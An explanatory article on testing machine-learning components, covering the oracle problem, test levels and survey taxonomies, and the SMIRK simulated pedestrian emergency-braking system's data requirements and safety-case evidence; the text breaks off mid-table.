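# Testing machine-learning components: test levels, the facets of testing scope, and safety-case evidence for perception

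## What it means to test a component that was learned from data

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers developed most testing methods for programs that people write line by line, but many systems now contain parts whose behaviour is learned from data. For example, a pedestrian detector in a car uses a neural network with millions of internal numbers. A training procedure adjusted these numbers until the network gave mostly right answers on a large set of example images. The trained network alone is the *model*. A *learned component* is the model together with the code that prepares its input and filters its output. A *perception module* is the part of a system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of detected pedestrians.

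Engineers can test a learned component at several levels, from the data behind it to the finished vehicle, and a good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. Most companies do not publish the details of this testing, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the source code, data and safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

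### How a conventional test works

A test gives a system some input and observes the output. Software engineers call whatever decides whether that output is acceptable the *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. It defines an oracle as a function that maps a sequence of inputs and observed responses to true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some sequences. The paper also posits a "ground truth" oracle that is always right. Nobody has one outside trivial cases, but it provides a standard for grading real oracles. A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete one accepts all correct behaviour. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge the output.

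*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) illustrates the ordinary case with a function that takes a date and returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar. A tester can enter 28 February 2024 and check that the function returns 29 February. The calendar rules determine the expected answer for every valid input, so the oracle is a simple equality check. There are too many dates to test them all, and passing tests don't prove that the function is correct for the untested dates. But a date function that is right on 99% of the tested dates isn't good enough. Any wrong answer is a bug, even if the developers decide that it isn't worth fixing.

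Checking a program against its specification in this way is *verification*, whereas *validation* checks whether the specification was right for the customer. In Kästner's example, a date function could pass every test and still be useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

### What changes when the behaviour comes from training

For pedestrians there is no equivalent of the calendar rules. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* uses the definition of a pedestrian as its example of a concept that is hard to specify and therefore attractive to learn from data. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels, and no one knows how to write rules over pixel values that separate the images containing a person from the rest. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, describe a shift from deduction to induction, in which an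 algorithm infers from examples the rules that programmers used to write. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) still starts its account of testing from the fact that there is no complete specification and that the expected output is unknown for most inputs.

Testers have labels instead of a specification. A label is a recorded answer for one example, such as a box drawn around the pedestrian in an image, and it serves as the oracle for that image only. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, calls this a particularly pernicious form of the oracle problem, arguing that people build learning systems to answer questions that have no previous answer. That seems too strong for pedestrian detection, since almost anyone can tell whether there is a person in a photograph. But someone has to label each image, which costs money,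 and labellers make mistakes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of benchmarks for language-model agents, points out that test runs rely on the oracle without checking it, so a wrong label goes unnoticed. This applies equally to images. SMIRK avoids the cost of labelling because the simulator that draws the pedestrian also records which pixels belong to it.

With labels for some inputs and rules for none, correctness becomes a matter of frequency. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model $h$ as the probability that its answer is right on an input $x$ from the distribution $D$ of future data:

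$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's output and $c(x)$ is the true answer. No one can compute this number, because the future data do not exist yet. Testers estimate it as the share of right answers on $m$ labelled examples,

$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{k}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of examples on which the model's output matches the label. The estimate is only as good as the sample. If a model gets 930 out of 1,000 independent images right, ordinary statistics put the true figure between roughly 91.4% and 94.6%, provided that the images resemble what the camera will see in use. If the 1,000 images are successive frames of one person crossing one road, they are nearly copies of each other and the calculation means very little.

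Researchers disagree about why ordinary testing fits learned components so badly. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, attribute much of the difficulty to non-determinism: the same input can produce different outputs in consecutive runs. Kästner rejects this explanation because most models are deterministic once training is over, and running the same cancer scan through a model a hundred times doesn't help establish the right diagnosis. Kästner's argument is more convincing for a finished model such as SMIRK's detector. Marijan and Gotlieb have a point about systems that continue to learn, and about retraining, after which earlier test results may no longer describe the model in the car.

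A learned component can also have faults in more places. When the date function fails, the fault is in the function or the test. Zhang and colleagues list three places to search when a model performs badly. There may be too little data, or the data may be badly labelled or unlike the inputs that the model will meet later. The learning program, the code that runs the training, may contain a typo or a poorly chosen algorithm. The framework, a library such as PyTorch that supplies the algorithms, may have bugs. The model can also be the wrong kind for the problem, even if it is implemented correctly. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that with $n$ potential faults in the data and $m$ in the model, a tester faces $n \times m$ combinations before considering errors in the code. They also point out that no oracle exists for the parameters that training produces. A programmer can't look at the 7.5 million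 parameters in SMIRK's detector and see that one is wrong.

### Training, validation and test data

A model with enough parameters can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model to the *training data* and use the *validation data* to decide, for example, how long to train or which candidate model to keep. They hold back the *test data* until the end, then use them to estimate the model's correctness.

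The division between training and test data is easy to compromise. Kästner describes developers who test a model, dislike the result, improve the model and test again on the same data. Their decision to continue was a training decision based on the test data, so the second score is no longer independent. Dividing the data at random also causes problems when examples are related. If scans of one patient are in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient.

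SMIRK's developers guarded against both problems, though they used slightly different names for the sets. They split their *development data* into training and validation parts in a ratio of about 80 to 20, keeping all frames of a video sequence in the same part. They used the validation part, 27,843 images, to choose the confidence score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. They checked their own work on the *internal test data*. Once the model was ready for release, engineers at Infotiv, a company in the project that had no part in building the model, tested it independently on a third set, the *verification data*.

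The sets also contain different people. The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures, and the model trained on three: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. The verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a road worker. A model that had memorised the three training figures would do poorly on these, so this is a harder test than the usual random split, which draws all sets from the same distribution. But the roads, lighting and rendering software are the same in all the sets.

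### Two meanings of "testing"

Much confusion in this field arises because machine-learning researchers and software testers mean different things by "test". As Marijan and Gotlieb explain, the researchers test a model to estimate its prediction accuracy and improve it, while software testers check whether a system meets its requirements, including those on robustness, reliability or speed, and look for the faults if it doesn't. Ideally, software testing produces a list of failures that someone can reproduce and repair, rather than an accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues follow the software testers' usage. They define machine-learning testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs, where a bug is any imperfection that makes existing conditions differ from required ones, and they exclude ordinary work on accuracy measures from their survey.

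Kästner would drop the word "bug" for models altogether. No one rejects a model over one wrong prediction, so it makes more sense to ask whether the model fits its purpose, which is validation. One of SMIRK's requirements suggests a middle position by limiting the share of pedestrians that the component may miss within 50 metres to 7%. An engineer can strictly verify a model against that figure, although the result applies to a whole set of images. Whether 7% is the right limit is still a question of validation, and a much harder one. The limit also conflicts with a requirement one level up, which is that the component identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios.

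### SMIRK and its two hazards

A Swedish project of research institutes and companies developed SMIRK to help drivers on country roads by braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers stress that no one should install it in a real vehicle.

The radar first detects objects ahead, but it cannot distinguish a person from a traffic cone. For each object, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. At the top permitted speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds. Borg and colleagues checked the threshold against braking distances.

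The detector is a YOLOv5 network, one of a family of models that find and classify objects in a single pass over the image. If it reports a pedestrian, the image goes to the *safety cage*, a run-time check that rejects detections unlike the training data. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image to a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the training images, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks the image as an anomaly. Hand-written rules also check that the detection is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

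A system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. It covers single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings between green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The ODD excludes other objects, but the data specification lists boxes, cones and similar shapes that SMIRK may still encounter and must not brake for.

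Within this domain the developers identified two hazards. A *missed pedestrian* means that the car fails to brake for a person. The likely harm is very severe, but the driver can still brake. *Ghost braking* means that the car brakes hard when no pedestrian is in danger. This too can kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily will miss fewer of them but cause more ghost braking.

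### Why problems move up to the assembled system

Conventional testing relies heavily on unit tests, which check one function alone. Integration tests check several parts together, and system tests check the whole. Zhang and colleagues argue that unit testing works less well for a learned system because the behaviour that matters is emergent. It results from the data, the learning program and the framework acting together, and low accuracy is typically their joint product. It is therefore less obvious how to divide the system into units that can be tested in isolation, and the difficulties shift to the integration and system levels. Errors also grow or shrink as they pass from part to part, which makes faults hard to locate. A later literature review, *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), still lists emergent behaviour and entangled components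 among the challenges of testing.

Zhang and colleagues concede that ordinary software has these problems too, but say that learning makes them more far-reaching. The argument also has a gap, because their example concerns the parts used to make a model, while integration and system tests mostly concern the parts that run beside it, such as radar, filters and brakes. The fact that a model is hard to take apart doesn't by itself show that its failures will appear only once it is in the car.

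In SMIRK, one error can affect braking more than several errors do. If the detector misses a pedestrian in three frames and finds them in the fourth, a test that scores each image separately would count three errors. At ten frames per second, the car loses 0.3 seconds, or about 6 metres at top speed, which may not matter if the pedestrian is still far off. If the detector works perfectly but the safety cage wrongly rejects the first frame, the same test would count one error. However, SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so it ignores that pedestrian in every later frame and the car never brakes.

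## How surveys divide the scope of machine-learning testing

A count of missed pedestrians per image and a count of collisions per simulated drive are both test results, but they cover very different amounts of a system. Researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting such tests. These schemes overlap a good deal but use the same words for different things, most confusingly "level", "facet" and "online". A reader moving between surveys can therefore easily compare figures that don't measure the same thing.

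### The surveys and the papers they cover

Most of the vocabulary comes from three literature reviews whose searches ended between January and May 2019. Zhang and colleagues ran 81 keyword searches in three databases, but these supplied only 50 of their 144 papers. They found another 59 by following references and received the remaining 35 from authors they had emailed. Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, in *Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, screened 1,175 candidates, kept 47, and then added 23 by following citations. Their database search had returned none of those 23, which they attributed to the field being scattered over several disciplines. They cover only functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job, and leave out security.

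Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) applied the strictest filter in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*. The 37 papers they kept from 1,654 candidates were all peer-reviewed. Twenty of the 37 date from 2018, so the selection mostly shows what researchers were doing that year.

Song, Borg and colleagues (2022) pooled the three reviews in *Exploring ML testing in practice* and found 180 different papers. They counted 138 papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey instead of 144, presumably because they used another version of it. By their count, the three lists have 245 entries, of which 65 are repeats. The reviews are therefore not independent, and any agreement between them that researchers have neglected a topic is based partly on the same papers.

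| Survey | Studies | Search ended | Unreviewed papers | Main divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 144 | May 2019 | Included | Property, component, workflow, application |
| Riccio and colleagues | 70 | February 2019 | Included | Context, testing approach, evaluation |
| Sherin and colleagues | 37 | January 2019 | Excluded | Contribution, type of research, testing approach |
| Song and colleagues | 180 | Pooled from the other three | Included | Scope, context, effect, intervention |

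### What the first three reviews sort by

Zhang and colleagues ask what a test checks, where the bug may be, how the tester proceeds and what the system is for. The "where" consists of the data, the learning program and the framework. The "how" is a workflow that runs from choosing inputs and finding an oracle to judging the tests and repairing the bugs. The "what" is a list of properties. Besides correctness it contains robustness, security, privacy, efficiency, fairness, interpretability and "model relevance", which means that the model is no more complex than the data require. Some of these have exact definitions. Robustness, for instance, is the loss of correctness when something disturbs the system:

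$$r = E(S) - E(\delta(S))$$

Here $E(S)$ is the correctness of the system $S$, and $\delta(S)$ is the same system after a disturbance to its data, its learning program or its framework. If a detector is right on 93% of clean images and on 88% of the same images with added noise, $r$ is 0.05, and a smaller $r$ is better.

Riccio and colleagues add two divisions that later authors adopted: the test level, which is how much of the system a test covers, and access, which is what the tester may look at. A *black-box* test uses only inputs and outputs. For example, the tester shows SMIRK's detector an image and looks at the box it draws. A *data-box* test also uses the training or test data, for example to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. A *white-box* test may use everything, including the network's weights and its neuron activations, the numbers that its internal units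 produce for a given image. Riccio and colleagues introduced the data-box category because many techniques depend on the training data but not on the network's internals. In their collection, 29 papers need black-box access, 11 data-box access and 30 white-box access.

Sherin and colleagues use only the two traditional categories, and they count 26 black-box techniques and nine white-box ones. Black-box techniques are therefore 74% of their total, against 41% for Riccio and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a reviewer without a data-box category has to class those papers as black-box or white-box. But even if all of them were counted as black-box, Riccio and colleagues' figure would rise only to 57%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the two collections, or from different judgements about particular techniques.

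Sherin and colleagues don't record the test level. They use the word "facet" for both the kind of contribution a paper makes (a technique, a tool, a metric) and the kind of research behind it (a proposal with a small example, a laboratory experiment, an extensive evaluation).

### Four facets, and four aspects of one facet

Song and colleagues were starting a project with Axis Communications, where a team builds software that counts people in video, and the four researchers and four Axis employees needed a common vocabulary. They adopted SERP, a structure that one of them had helped design to match problems in industry with published solutions. In SERP, a *facet* is an independent dimension for describing either a problem or a solution.

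There are four facets. *Scope* is the testing activity that the work concerns. *Context* is anything that may affect whether a solution works in a given place, and it has eight entries: programming language, access to the system's parts, framework, type of learning, test set-up, application, type of system and domain. *Effect* is the desired change in the testing, which can be to solve an unsolved problem, improve an existing solution or diagnose the current situation. *Intervention* is the technique that brings about the change. Song and colleagues did not subdivide this last facet because they started with problems and did not yet have solutions to describe.

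One of Axis's questions, whether its test scenarios were good enough to reveal faults in the whole system, shows how the facets fit together. The effect is to diagnose, the scope is system-level testing, and the context is a neural network that counts people. The intervention is left unspecified, to be found in the literature.

The scope facet has four aspects of its own. Two come from general software testing:

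- the testing process, meaning the step of the work, such as designing tests or running them;
- the test level.

The other two are specific to machine learning:

- the part of the system under test, such as the data set, the learning program or the trained model;
- the mode, which is offline or online.

Zhang and colleagues' workflow became the testing process, and their components became the parts. Riccio and colleagues' levels stayed levels, while access moved from the scope to the context. The properties have no place in the scope, because none of its four aspects, as Song and colleagues describe them, covers whether a test is about correctness, speed or fairness. Suppose an engineer runs SMIRK's detector on the same images twice, once to check whether it misses children more often than adults and once to measure how long it takes. The two tests have the same level, part and mode, and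 the scope facet does not distinguish them.

Song and colleagues call their taxonomy work in progress, and only one company has checked it. It still influenced SMIRK somewhat, partly because Markus Borg co-wrote both papers.

### The test levels

Borg and colleagues name six kinds of testing for a system with a learned component and credit the list to Song and colleagues. The table defines each kind and describes what it involves for SMIRK.

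| Level | What the test covers | Example for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | The data themselves | A script checks how distances to the pedestrian are distributed over the images |
| Model | The trained network alone | The detector's boxes are compared with the labels on the verification data |
| Unit | One piece of ordinary code | A test gives known speeds to the code that calculates time to collision |
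| Integration | Two or more parts together | A detection passes from the detector to the safety cage |
| System | The complete system | The simulated car drives towards a pedestrian |
| Acceptance | The complete system, with the customer as judge | A carmaker decides whether SMIRK meets its needs |

Riccio and colleagues divide testing into four levels: input, model, integration and system. They took the definitions of integration and system testing from a standard software engineering glossary and wrote their own for input and model testing. Input tests check for reasons why training might go wrong, such as too few night scenes in the data, rather than directly for failures. Model tests examine the model in isolation. Riccio and colleagues regard these as equivalent to unit tests for trained components, so their scheme doesn't need a separate unit level. Integration tests check for problems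 between parts that each work correctly alone. Their example is a car whose pedestrian protection requires a swerve that its lane keeping prevents. System tests check the complete system against its requirements.

Not all of the six levels widen the scope of the one before. Unit tests and model tests cover different parts of the same component, and neither contains the other. Acceptance tests may run exactly the same system as system tests, but they differ in who judges the result and by what standard.

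Borg and colleagues also introduce some confusion. They write that SMIRK's tests focus on four aspects of the scope facet, then list data set, model, unit and system testing. In Song and colleagues' taxonomy, the four aspects are process, level, part and mode. SMIRK's four items all fall under one aspect, the level, or perhaps under two, since Song and colleagues file their own questions about the data set under the parts of the system. Both lists have four items, which may explain the mistake. The mistake doesn't affect the tests, but readers who take the sentence literally will expect SMIRK's test plan to cover four dimensions of scope.

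### Two meanings of "online"

In the sense that matters most for driving, the mode of a test depends on whether the model can influence its own inputs. *Offline testing* runs the model on recorded or pre-generated inputs. *Online testing* runs it inside a system whose outputs change the inputs it receives next. If SMIRK brakes, for example, the car slows down, which changes the next camera image. Borg and colleagues use this sense when they complain that research on testing has mostly dealt with image collections cut off from any running system.

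Zhang and colleagues use "online" for tests run after deployment, with real users. Their examples are monitoring a system while it runs and A/B testing, in which some users get the old model and some get the new one. A related method begins with a short A/B test and then sends most of the traffic to whichever model did better. They give three reasons for testing online: test data usually don't fully represent future data, laboratory tests miss circumstances such as lost data and delayed calls, and business figures such as click-through rates can only be measured in real use.

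A test can be online in one sense and offline in the other. SMIRK's simulated drives are online in the first sense, because the car reacts, but offline for Zhang and colleagues, because they take place before deployment. If a carmaker installed a new detector in customers' cars and recorded its detections without connecting it to the brakes, that would be online testing in Zhang and colleagues' sense, but there would be no loop, since the detector could not change what the camera sees. A claim that a system "passed online testing" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense is meant. From here on, "online" means that the component is tested in a loop, where its output affects its later input.

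### One SMIRK test, classified

In one of SMIRK's scripted drives, a businesswoman starts 5 metres to the right of the road and 25 to 50 metres ahead of the car. She crosses at a right angle at 1 metre per second while the car approaches at 10 to 15 metres per second. Borg and colleagues chose the exact distance and speed so that the car hits her unless SMIRK intervenes. The test passes if SMIRK starts emergency braking.

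This is system-level testing because all of SMIRK runs: the radar logic, the detector, the safety cage and the code that controls the brakes. The testing mode is online.

The part being tested is harder to name. Song and colleagues sort their questions under three headings: the data set, the learning program and the learned model. The drive exercises two learned models, the detector and the safety cage's autoencoder, but also much hand-written code that fits none of these headings. It doesn't run the learning program. If the test fails, the cause may still be in the training data, which contain no businesswoman. The best entry is probably "learned models and surrounding code", with a note that the fault may be in a part the test doesn't exercise.

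The process aspect fits even less well, because a finished test has been through every step, from designing the scenario to running it and comparing the outcome with the expected one. The aspect suits research papers better, since a paper usually improves one step. For the drive itself, the sensible entry is execution and evaluation.

If the testers instead run the detector alone on stored images of the same businesswoman, the test is offline and at the model level. The expected result also changes from the car braking to the detector's box matching the label.

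SMIRK's developers call this drive a system test but file its outcome under "Integration Testing Results", so anyone who searches the safety case for integration tests in the usual sense will find system tests. The title comes from AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. AMLAS prescribes a document of that name for the stage where the model goes into the larger system.

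### Cases that fit badly

The surveys differ on whether the data set is a test level or a part. Zhang and colleagues treat data as a component that may contain bugs, and Song and colleagues list the data set among the parts. Riccio and colleagues include an input level, and Borg and colleagues explicitly call data set testing a level.

If a test level is defined by how much of the system a test assembles, the data set fits the definition poorly, because testing it often involves assembling nothing. The reasons for calling it a level are practical. Engineers can check the data before a model exists, the check has its own pass or fail result, and it finds faults that would cost more to find later.

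Some techniques show that the part being tested and the test level are separate questions. In mutation testing, an engineer plants faults in a program or model and counts how many of them the tests expose. Song and colleagues include an adaptation of this method among the ways to test a data set. Testing a collection of test images this way requires running many faulty models on it, so the part is the data set and the level is the model. For a plain check of label quality or balance, the part and the level are both the data set, and the distinction can safely be ignored.

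*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical automated car as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data for the perception module, planning uses that module's output to choose a path, and control steers and brakes. Suppose a company records sensor data from a thousand real drives and later feeds it through a new version of the whole chain. Every module runs, so this looks like a system-level test, but the control module's decisions have no effect on the recorded data.

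Replay can satisfy Riccio and colleagues' formal definition, which requires checking a complete, integrated system against its requirements. Their explanation adds that the test runs the system in its intended operating environment, simulated or real. A recording is not such an environment because it doesn't react to the system.

A recording does not respond to the software under test, and how much this matters depends on the requirement. For example, a car might be travelling at 70 km/h in a recording in which the driver never braked. Until the new software first commands braking, its inputs are exactly what they would have been on the road, so replay can show when it issues that command. After that, the recording no longer matches what the car would have done. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the real car would be 4 metres behind the recorded one after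 one second and 16 metres behind it after two. The images would then show a pedestrian much closer than she would be. A replay can therefore test "brake no later than two seconds before impact", but not "avoid the collision". The clearest label for such a test is system level, offline mode. This combination shows why Song and colleagues were right to keep level and mode separate, although in practice most model tests are offline and most simulated drives are online.

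Tang and colleagues mention another awkward design, the end-to-end module, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. The model is nearly the whole driving system, so a model test on stored images and a system test in a simulator may cover almost the same software. The two tests differ mainly in mode.

Riccio and colleagues define input testing to include checks on data that arrive while the system is in use, so the checks made by SMIRK's safety cage, a run-time monitor, count as input testing. Song and colleagues excluded such monitors from their search for ways to test a data set, because a monitor examines the operating environment and not the stored data.

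Song and colleagues' choice seems better for planning tests. The safety cage is part of SMIRK and has its own errors, so it needs testing like any other part. Counting it as a test as well would list the same software both as something to test and as a test.

### What researchers had neglected

Riccio and colleagues surveyed 70 papers, of which 45 work at model level, 19 at system level, five at input level and one at integration level. They conclude that researchers mostly test models in isolation and should find out whether faults in a model affect the system's behaviour.

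The figure of five probably overstates the work on data. According to the same survey's list of research problems, three of the five papers are about monitors that look for unusual inputs at run time. Another ranks test inputs so that people can label the most useful ones first, and the last derives test cases from real or simulated traffic. The survey places the two papers it lists under data quality at model level. The bar chart of levels therefore doesn't show how many of the 70 papers examine a training set before training.

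All three reviews find that research focuses mainly on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues count around 120 such papers out of 144, with three on unsupervised learning, which has no labels, and one on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Sherin and colleagues report 16 techniques that support unsupervised learning, a higher count because they consider what a technique could be applied to, and about half of their techniques are general enough for both supervised and unsupervised learning. They too want more work on reinforcement learning.

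Coverage of the tested properties is similarly uneven. Correctness and robustness account for 93 of the papers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, and only a few test interpretability, privacy or efficiency. Of the 35 techniques Sherin and colleagues collected, 30 test function, mostly classification accuracy, and the other five deal with security and safety. Riccio and colleagues could not have found such a gap because they searched only for functional testing.

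The evidence behind the techniques was also thin. Riccio and colleagues found that 56 of 70 papers had only an academic evaluation, using open-source systems in a laboratory. Eight included a company's own systems, and six had no evaluation. Sherin and colleagues rated the experimental design of 37 papers, and 30 fell short of full marks. Nine of those papers presented a tool, but only three of the tools could be downloaded. An engineer at a carmaker who picked a technique from these surveys would often have had to rebuild it without knowing whether it worked on anything larger than a set of handwritten digits.

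These counts cover work published up to early 2019, and the share of each topic has surely changed since. They are also a poor guide to what companies do, because a company can run thousands of system tests a night without publishing a paper about them.

### Revisions in 2026

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) starts from the property under test, which Song and colleagues' scope facet doesn't include. A quality model is an organised list of the attributes that make software good, such as speed or ease of repair. The international standard ISO 25059 already provides one for AI systems. Lewis and colleagues object that it mixes attributes of the whole system with attributes of the learned component, so a team that builds only the component can't tell which ones it can test.

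They collected 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier papers and merged the duplicates into 80 groups. Four of them then marked each group with one or more of three types: testable on the component, belonging to the system but placing requirements on the component, or testable only on the complete system. They marked 44 groups as testable on the component, and 40 of these also as system attributes that place requirements on it. Ten groups belonged strictly to the system. After further merging, the final model has 30 attributes in seven categories.

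Their example of a system attribute is co-existence, the ability to share a computer with other products without harming them. A component's developer can't test that alone, but the system's architects can turn it into limits on the component's memory and running time, which the developer can test. SMIRK has such a requirement. Its pedestrian recognition component must process at least ten images per second, a figure that makes sense only given how far the car travels between images. The component's developers could measure the speed themselves if someone told them the required figure and which computer the component will run on, but in SMIRK the check is one of the system tests.

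Song and colleagues' scheme records the level at which a test runs, whereas Lewis and colleagues usefully ask which levels could reveal the answer at all. They also give a separate level to the component, which they define as the trained model, the pipeline that prepares its data and any code that processes its output. The list of six has no name for a test of exactly those parts, so one would have to call it a small integration test.

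The line between component and system is not obvious, however. When the four researchers first marked the groups separately, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the remaining cases by discussion, and another team might have settled some differently. Their survey of practitioners had only 22 complete responses, all from invited people at three kinds of organisation. Asked which properties they test or ought to test, these people named accuracy and related properties far more often than anything else. That fits the old dominance of model tests in the literature, though 22 responses are too few to establish what the industry does.

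Language models fit another part of the scheme poorly. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) covers products such as a clinical research platform with an assistant built on a large language model. Zhou divides the tests by three layers of the product: guardrails, which enforce rules on what the assistant may accept or answer; orchestration, the code between the application and the model; and the surrounding system. Each layer has tests for six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability under change, and deliberate misuse.

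The older levels partly survive in this arrangement. A test of one guardrail resembles a test of SMIRK's safety cage, and a test of the orchestration layer is close to an integration test. The bottom of the list changes most, because a firm that rents its language model from a provider usually can't examine the training data or the learning program, two of the parts in Song and colleagues' taxonomy. The provider may also replace the model. Zhou points out that the assistant's behaviour can then change without any visible change to the host application's code, and therefore recommends regression tests, which repeat old tests after every change. SMIRK's developers don't have this problem, because they trained the detector themselves and can keep the exact file they tested. Zhou based the framework on earlier literature and experience with one product, so it is better evidence of where the old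 levels no longer fit than of how well the new layers work.

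## Testing the data set

A test of a data set checks whether the stored images and labels are fit for training or testing a model. Borg and colleagues define it as automatic checks that the data have specific properties. If a script finds that no image shows a pedestrian closer than 20 metres, the team needs more images, regardless of which model it trains later. Running SMIRK's detector on the same images is a model test, because it treats a wrong bounding box as an error by the detector.

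The distinction is less clear when engineers use a model to judge the data. If a trained detector reports a pedestrian where there is no label, either the detector or the labelling could be wrong, and someone has to look at the image to tell which.

### SMIRK's images

Borg and colleagues generated all their data with scripts in the simulator. In each scenario, the camera stands still while one person moves in a straight line at a constant speed. For people crossing the road, the scripts combine two directions (from the left and from the right), four speeds (1 to 4 metres per second), seven angles and ten starting distances (10 to 100 metres), which gives 2 × 4 × 7 × 10 = 560 scenarios. For people moving along the road, they combine two directions (towards the camera and away from it), the same four speeds and seven sideways positions, which gives another 2 × 4 × 7 = 56. Each of the eight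 pedestrian figures appears in all 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928.

Another 100 scenarios show the basic shapes that the car must not brake for. Each of the five shapes crosses at a right angle at 4 metres per second, from either side and ten distances. The simulator saves ten images per second, each with a second file that marks the pedestrian's pixels. The collection takes up about 185 gigabytes.

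| Set | Pedestrian figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

Borg and colleagues kept the figures and shapes in separate sets because images within such a narrow ODD look very much alike.

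### Four properties of safety-relevant data

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements and grouped them under four properties from earlier research on safety assurance: the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

*Relevant* data show the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For example, every SMIRK image with a pedestrian must contain exactly one, because the ODD allows no more. The developers reviewed the scripts that generate the images and looked through a sample of the output. An automatic check compares the size of each image with what the car's camera produces. Relevance depends on the ODD. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the catalogue page for the data, lists a later extension with 104 sequences of several pedestrians. These could be very useful for a future version of SMIRK, but they would all fail the current requirement.

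*Complete* data cover the whole range of those conditions. One requirement is that the images show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and a plot of the distances confirmed this. Another is that they show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. For this, the developers relied on a plot of the widths and heights of the boxes. The boxes vary a lot in shape, which suggests arms and legs in many positions, and the developers took this as evidence that the data meet the requirement.

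That check is too indirect. The scripts use only four speeds, from 3.6 to 14.4 km/h, so the data include no stationary pedestrians. SMIRK's ODD does include them, and Borg and colleagues note that some detection systems have trouble with them. A simple query on the recorded speeds would have found the gap. It may not matter much to a detector that sees one image at a time, since a person in mid-stride can look much like a person standing.

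A data set can also meet a requirement with very few images. SMIRK's data must include partial views of pedestrians. The ODD contains no objects that could block the view of a pedestrian, so the testers counted people who touch the edge of the image as they enter or leave it. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 images in the verification data (about 0.5%) show this, but they are enough to pass a check that only looks for the existence of partial views.

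*Balanced* data contain enough examples of each relevant group. SMIRK's requirements cover gender and age, and the developers checked both by counting the human figures across all three data sets together. Of the eight figures, one is a child and three are women. This combined count doesn't describe the development data, from which the model learns. Those data contain two men, one woman and no child. The simulator's catalogue has only one child, and the team made the reasonable choice to keep it as a hard test for the finished model instead of training on it.

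*Accurate* data have correct labels. In SMIRK, each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. A script calculates the boxes from the marked pixels, so Borg and colleagues regard accuracy as built in, though they also inspected a sample by hand. Correct labels can still lead to misleading test results. In one image, most of the pedestrian is out of view, and a single pixel below the visible arm probably makes the correct box much taller. The detector drew a smaller box around what was visible, and the test counted this as an error.

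The developers automated many checks with a software library called Great Expectations. Some checks enforce fixed rules, such as that every box must lie inside its image. Others concern distributions, such as where pedestrians appear in the image. A map of the box centres showed people entering from the sides and a larger share directly in front of the car.

Nobody could say in advance what the right colour distribution was, so the team used the existing images as the standard for new ones. A batch of night scenes would stand out. But this check can't show that the original images were too uniform, because it only compares new images with them.

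All these checks assume that the requirements are right. Reviewers from the partner organisations examined the requirements by reading the data specification separately, then meeting to compare the problems they found.

### Measuring how representative the data are

Borg and colleagues compared the pedestrians in their data with statistics from the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency. They had designed the data to resemble fatal accidents in Sweden, but raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. The table also gives the shares in the development data, assuming each pedestrian figure appears in the same number of scenarios.

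| Group | Population | All accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK, all data | SMIRK, development data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
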